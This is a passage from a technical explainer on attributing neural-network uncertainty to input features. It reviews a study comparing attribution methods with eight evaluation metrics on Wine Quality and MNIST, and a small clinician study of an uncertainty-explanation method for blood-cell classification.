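These studies use different tests and definitions of uncertainty, so their results are hard to compare. Schiller and colleagues (March 2026) proposed a common set of eight metrics and tried it on the covariance method, using the diagonal as the score for each feature. They varied the attribution method and how they generated the different predictions, using either Monte Carlo dropout or dropconnect, which switches off weights instead of neurons.

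The data were Wine Quality, a table with 11 features, and the handwritten digits of MNIST. For each dataset, they trained networks on five different splits of the data and explained 100 test samples per split. The metrics cover five properties:

- *Correctness:* feature flipping, with the uncertainty as the tracked output.
- *Consistency:* repeatability, or how similar the scores are when the calculation uses new random seeds. One version compares the scores by cosine similarity and another compares their ranks.
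- *Continuity:* relative input stability, the largest relative change in the scores after small changes to the input.
- *Compactness:* complexity, the entropy of the scores after rescaling them to add up to 1. A few dominant features give a low value.
- *Conveyance:* whether uncertainty from a known source shows up in the scores. Schiller and colleagues introduced this property and gave it three metrics, which the following paragraphs explain.

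Relative rank improvement measures how far a feature moves up the ranking when it takes an unusual value, which for Wine Quality was four standard deviations above the feature's mean. The metric is the old rank minus the new rank, divided by the old rank, so a feature that rises from fourth place to first scores 0.75.

Uncertainty conveyance similarity compares the scores with a prediction from theory, again by cosine and by rank. Dropout with probability $p$ changes a neuron's activation $a_j$ by a random amount with variance $p(1-p)a_j^2$. Applying the noise formula from the section on squared gradients to the relevance score $R_i$, instead of the output, gives

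$$\mathrm{Var}(R_i) \approx p(1-p) \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial R_i}{\partial a_j}\, a_j\right)^2.$$

In the running example, $h_1$ contributes 3 and −2 to the two features' scores, and $h_2$ contributes 3 and 4. With $p = 0.1$, the variances are $0.09 \cdot (9 + 9) = 1.62$ and $0.09 \cdot (4 + 16) = 1.80$. These variances are exact here because each score is a simple sum over the neurons that dropout affects.

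The table gives the results for Wine Quality, with dropout before the slash and dropconnect after it. Arrows show whether higher or lower values are better.

| Metric | LRP | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Sampled Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping ↓ | 1.12 / 0.90 | 1.12 / 0.89 | 1.12 / 0.90 | 1.22 / 0.94 | 1.21 / 0.95 |
| Repeatability, cosine ↑ | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
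| Repeatability, rank ↑ | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.13 / 0.12 |
| Input stability ↓ | 24 / 46 | 26 / 35 | 26 / 44 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 510 / 173 |
| Complexity ↓ | 1.72 / 1.69 | 1.70 / 1.62 | 1.70 / 1.57 | 2.38 / 2.38 | 2.36 / 2.36 |
| Rank improvement ↑ | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.70 | −0.50 / −0.50 | −2.01 / −2.01 |
| Conveyance similarity, cosine ↑ | 0.87 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.71 / 0.99 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.73 |
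| Conveyance similarity, rank ↑ | 0.88 / 0.98 | 0.90 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 0.98 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.12 |

### Why explainers that sample do badly

Schiller and colleagues included LIME and sampled Shapley values because they expected both to fail. Explainers that rely on random sampling add their own variance, which the diagonal can't separate from the networks' disagreement.

In the house-price example, all three models credit the floor area with exactly 200,000, so the variance of its score should be zero. If the explainer adds random errors with a standard deviation of 10,000, the expected variance of that score across the three models rises to about 67 million. The disagreement about age contributes 267 million, so the floor area would wrongly appear to be a considerable source of uncertainty. With more features, or with networks that differ less, the noise can obscure the real disagreement.

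This fits the results in the table. Sampled Shapley values reached a complexity of 2.38, close to the maximum for 11 features, $\log 11 \approx 2.40$, which occurs when all scores are equal. Nearly equal scores have an almost random order, so the rank repeatability is close to zero. The cosine version is barely affected, because two lists of nearly equal numbers have a high cosine similarity. Nearly equal scores also change little with the input, which probably explains why sampled Shapley values came first for input stability.

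Rank improvement shows the failure most clearly when compared with its possible range. Averaged over 11 features, it can range from −2.02 to 0.73, and a random ranking would score about −0.65. The altered feature therefore nearly always moved to first place with LRP and the gradient methods, and to last place with LIME. Sampled Shapley values gave a result close to chance.

### When the metrics disagree

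On MNIST, Schiller and colleagues left out LIME and replaced sampled Shapley values with GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at points between random references and the input. They inverted the colours of 25 random patches to make parts of the image unusual.

| Metric | LRP | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping ↓ | 0.75 / 0.51 | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.49 |
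| Complexity ↓ | 3.32 / 3.37 | 3.95 / 3.75 | 3.82 / 3.77 | 4.04 / 3.96 |
| Rank improvement ↑ | −0.41 / −0.44 | −0.34 / −0.33 | −0.33 / −0.32 | −0.14 / −0.17 |
| Conveyance similarity, cosine ↑ | 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.08 / 0.99 | 0.85 / 0.78 |

Repeatability was almost perfect for every method, and input stability was close to its ideal value of zero. But every method had a negative rank improvement, so on average the corrupted patches moved down the ranking.

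This may be partly due to the metric. A fall from first place to tenth scores −9, while a rise from tenth to first scores only 0.9, so a few large falls can outweigh many rises. Inverting a white stroke also turns it black, and if black is coded as zero, gradient × input gives those pixels a score of zero in every network. They then rank at the bottom however uncertain the prediction has become. Schiller and colleagues also leave open whether the scores or the metric explains the result.

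Dropconnect had better feature-flipping results than dropout on both datasets, and the gap was much larger than the differences between attribution methods. This doesn't show that its attributions are more accurate, because dropout and dropconnect produce different variances to explain. A simpler explanation for its high conveyance similarity is that Schiller and colleagues applied dropconnect only to the last layer, where the approximation is exact or nearly so, but applied dropout to several layers.

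With dropout on Wine Quality, the flipping area was above 1 for every method, which suggests that replacing the highest-scoring features tended to raise the uncertainty. CovLRP's own benchmark had much lower areas, but it used only the most uncertain test cases.

Schiller and colleagues also checked the metrics themselves. For each metric, they tested whether the samples that scored well with one attribution method also scored well with another. This correlation was below 0.5 for most metrics. For feature flipping, it was 0.82 on Wine Quality but only 0.04 on MNIST. The test compares the metric's results, so it doesn't show whether the methods highlight different features. The researchers also tested whether the attribution methods ranked in the same order from sample to sample. The order was mostly consistent for conveyance similarity, with correlations of 0.79–0.86, but the correlation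 for rank improvement on MNIST was 0.03. GradientSHAP's lead on that metric is therefore almost no help in predicting which method is best for a particular digit.

The two kinds of conveyance metric were almost uncorrelated across samples, with values between −0.11 and 0.09 on Wine Quality. Schiller and colleagues conclude that they capture different aspects of conveyance, which is plausible because one tests whether an unusual feature gets a higher score and the other tests whether dropout noise spreads as theory predicts. But one of them may also be a poor measure of conveyance, and a low correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the choice of metric can change which method ranks best. For example, with dropout on MNIST, LRP had the best conveyance similarity but the worst rank improvement.

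Which method is best therefore depends on the metric, the data and the source of the uncertainty. These results strongly support using deterministic explainers with the covariance method on tabular data. They don't support a ranking of LRP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, whose differences on Wine Quality were mostly small and changed direction between metrics. They also don't show how the covariance method compares with CLUE, UA-Backprop or the Shapley values of entropy, which weren't tested.

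### A test with doctors

All eight metrics are computed without users, so they don't measure whether an explanation helps anyone make a better decision. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) asked five medical experts to judge a network that classifies blood cells.

Their method, egRUE, adds a decoder that tries to reconstruct the input from the network's internal features. If $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction of feature $i$, and $\omega_i$ is that feature's share of the absolute attribution for the prediction, the uncertainty is

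$$\sigma(x) = \sum_i \omega_i\, |x_i - \hat{x}_i|.$$

Each term is one feature's contribution, so the explanation requires no further calculation. For a 71-year-old man whom another network had wrongly classified as having lung cancer, the largest contribution came from the feature "smoker". An oncologist commented that a yes-or-no answer was not enough and that one would need to know how much the man smoked.

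This definition of uncertainty works best for unusual inputs, which the decoder reconstructs badly. It can miss uncertainty about familiar inputs. If half of the patients with a common set of test results have a disease, the decoder may still reconstruct those results perfectly, and the measured uncertainty would then be zero.

In the study, each expert saw nine cells with the network's prediction and an uncertainty score, then a heatmap of the uncertainty. Before seeing the heatmaps, the experts agreed with the network in 12 of the 30 responses to wrong predictions. The heatmaps tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with a high uncertainty score. When a wrong prediction had a low score, the effect was mixed, and confidence rose in four of the 15 responses. The experts explained that the heatmap had matched their own doubts about the cell,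 so an explanation that seems reasonable can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

The study measured the experts' self-reported confidence but didn't test whether their diagnoses improved. It also had no comparison group that saw a different heatmap, so some of the effect may have come from looking at the cell a second time.
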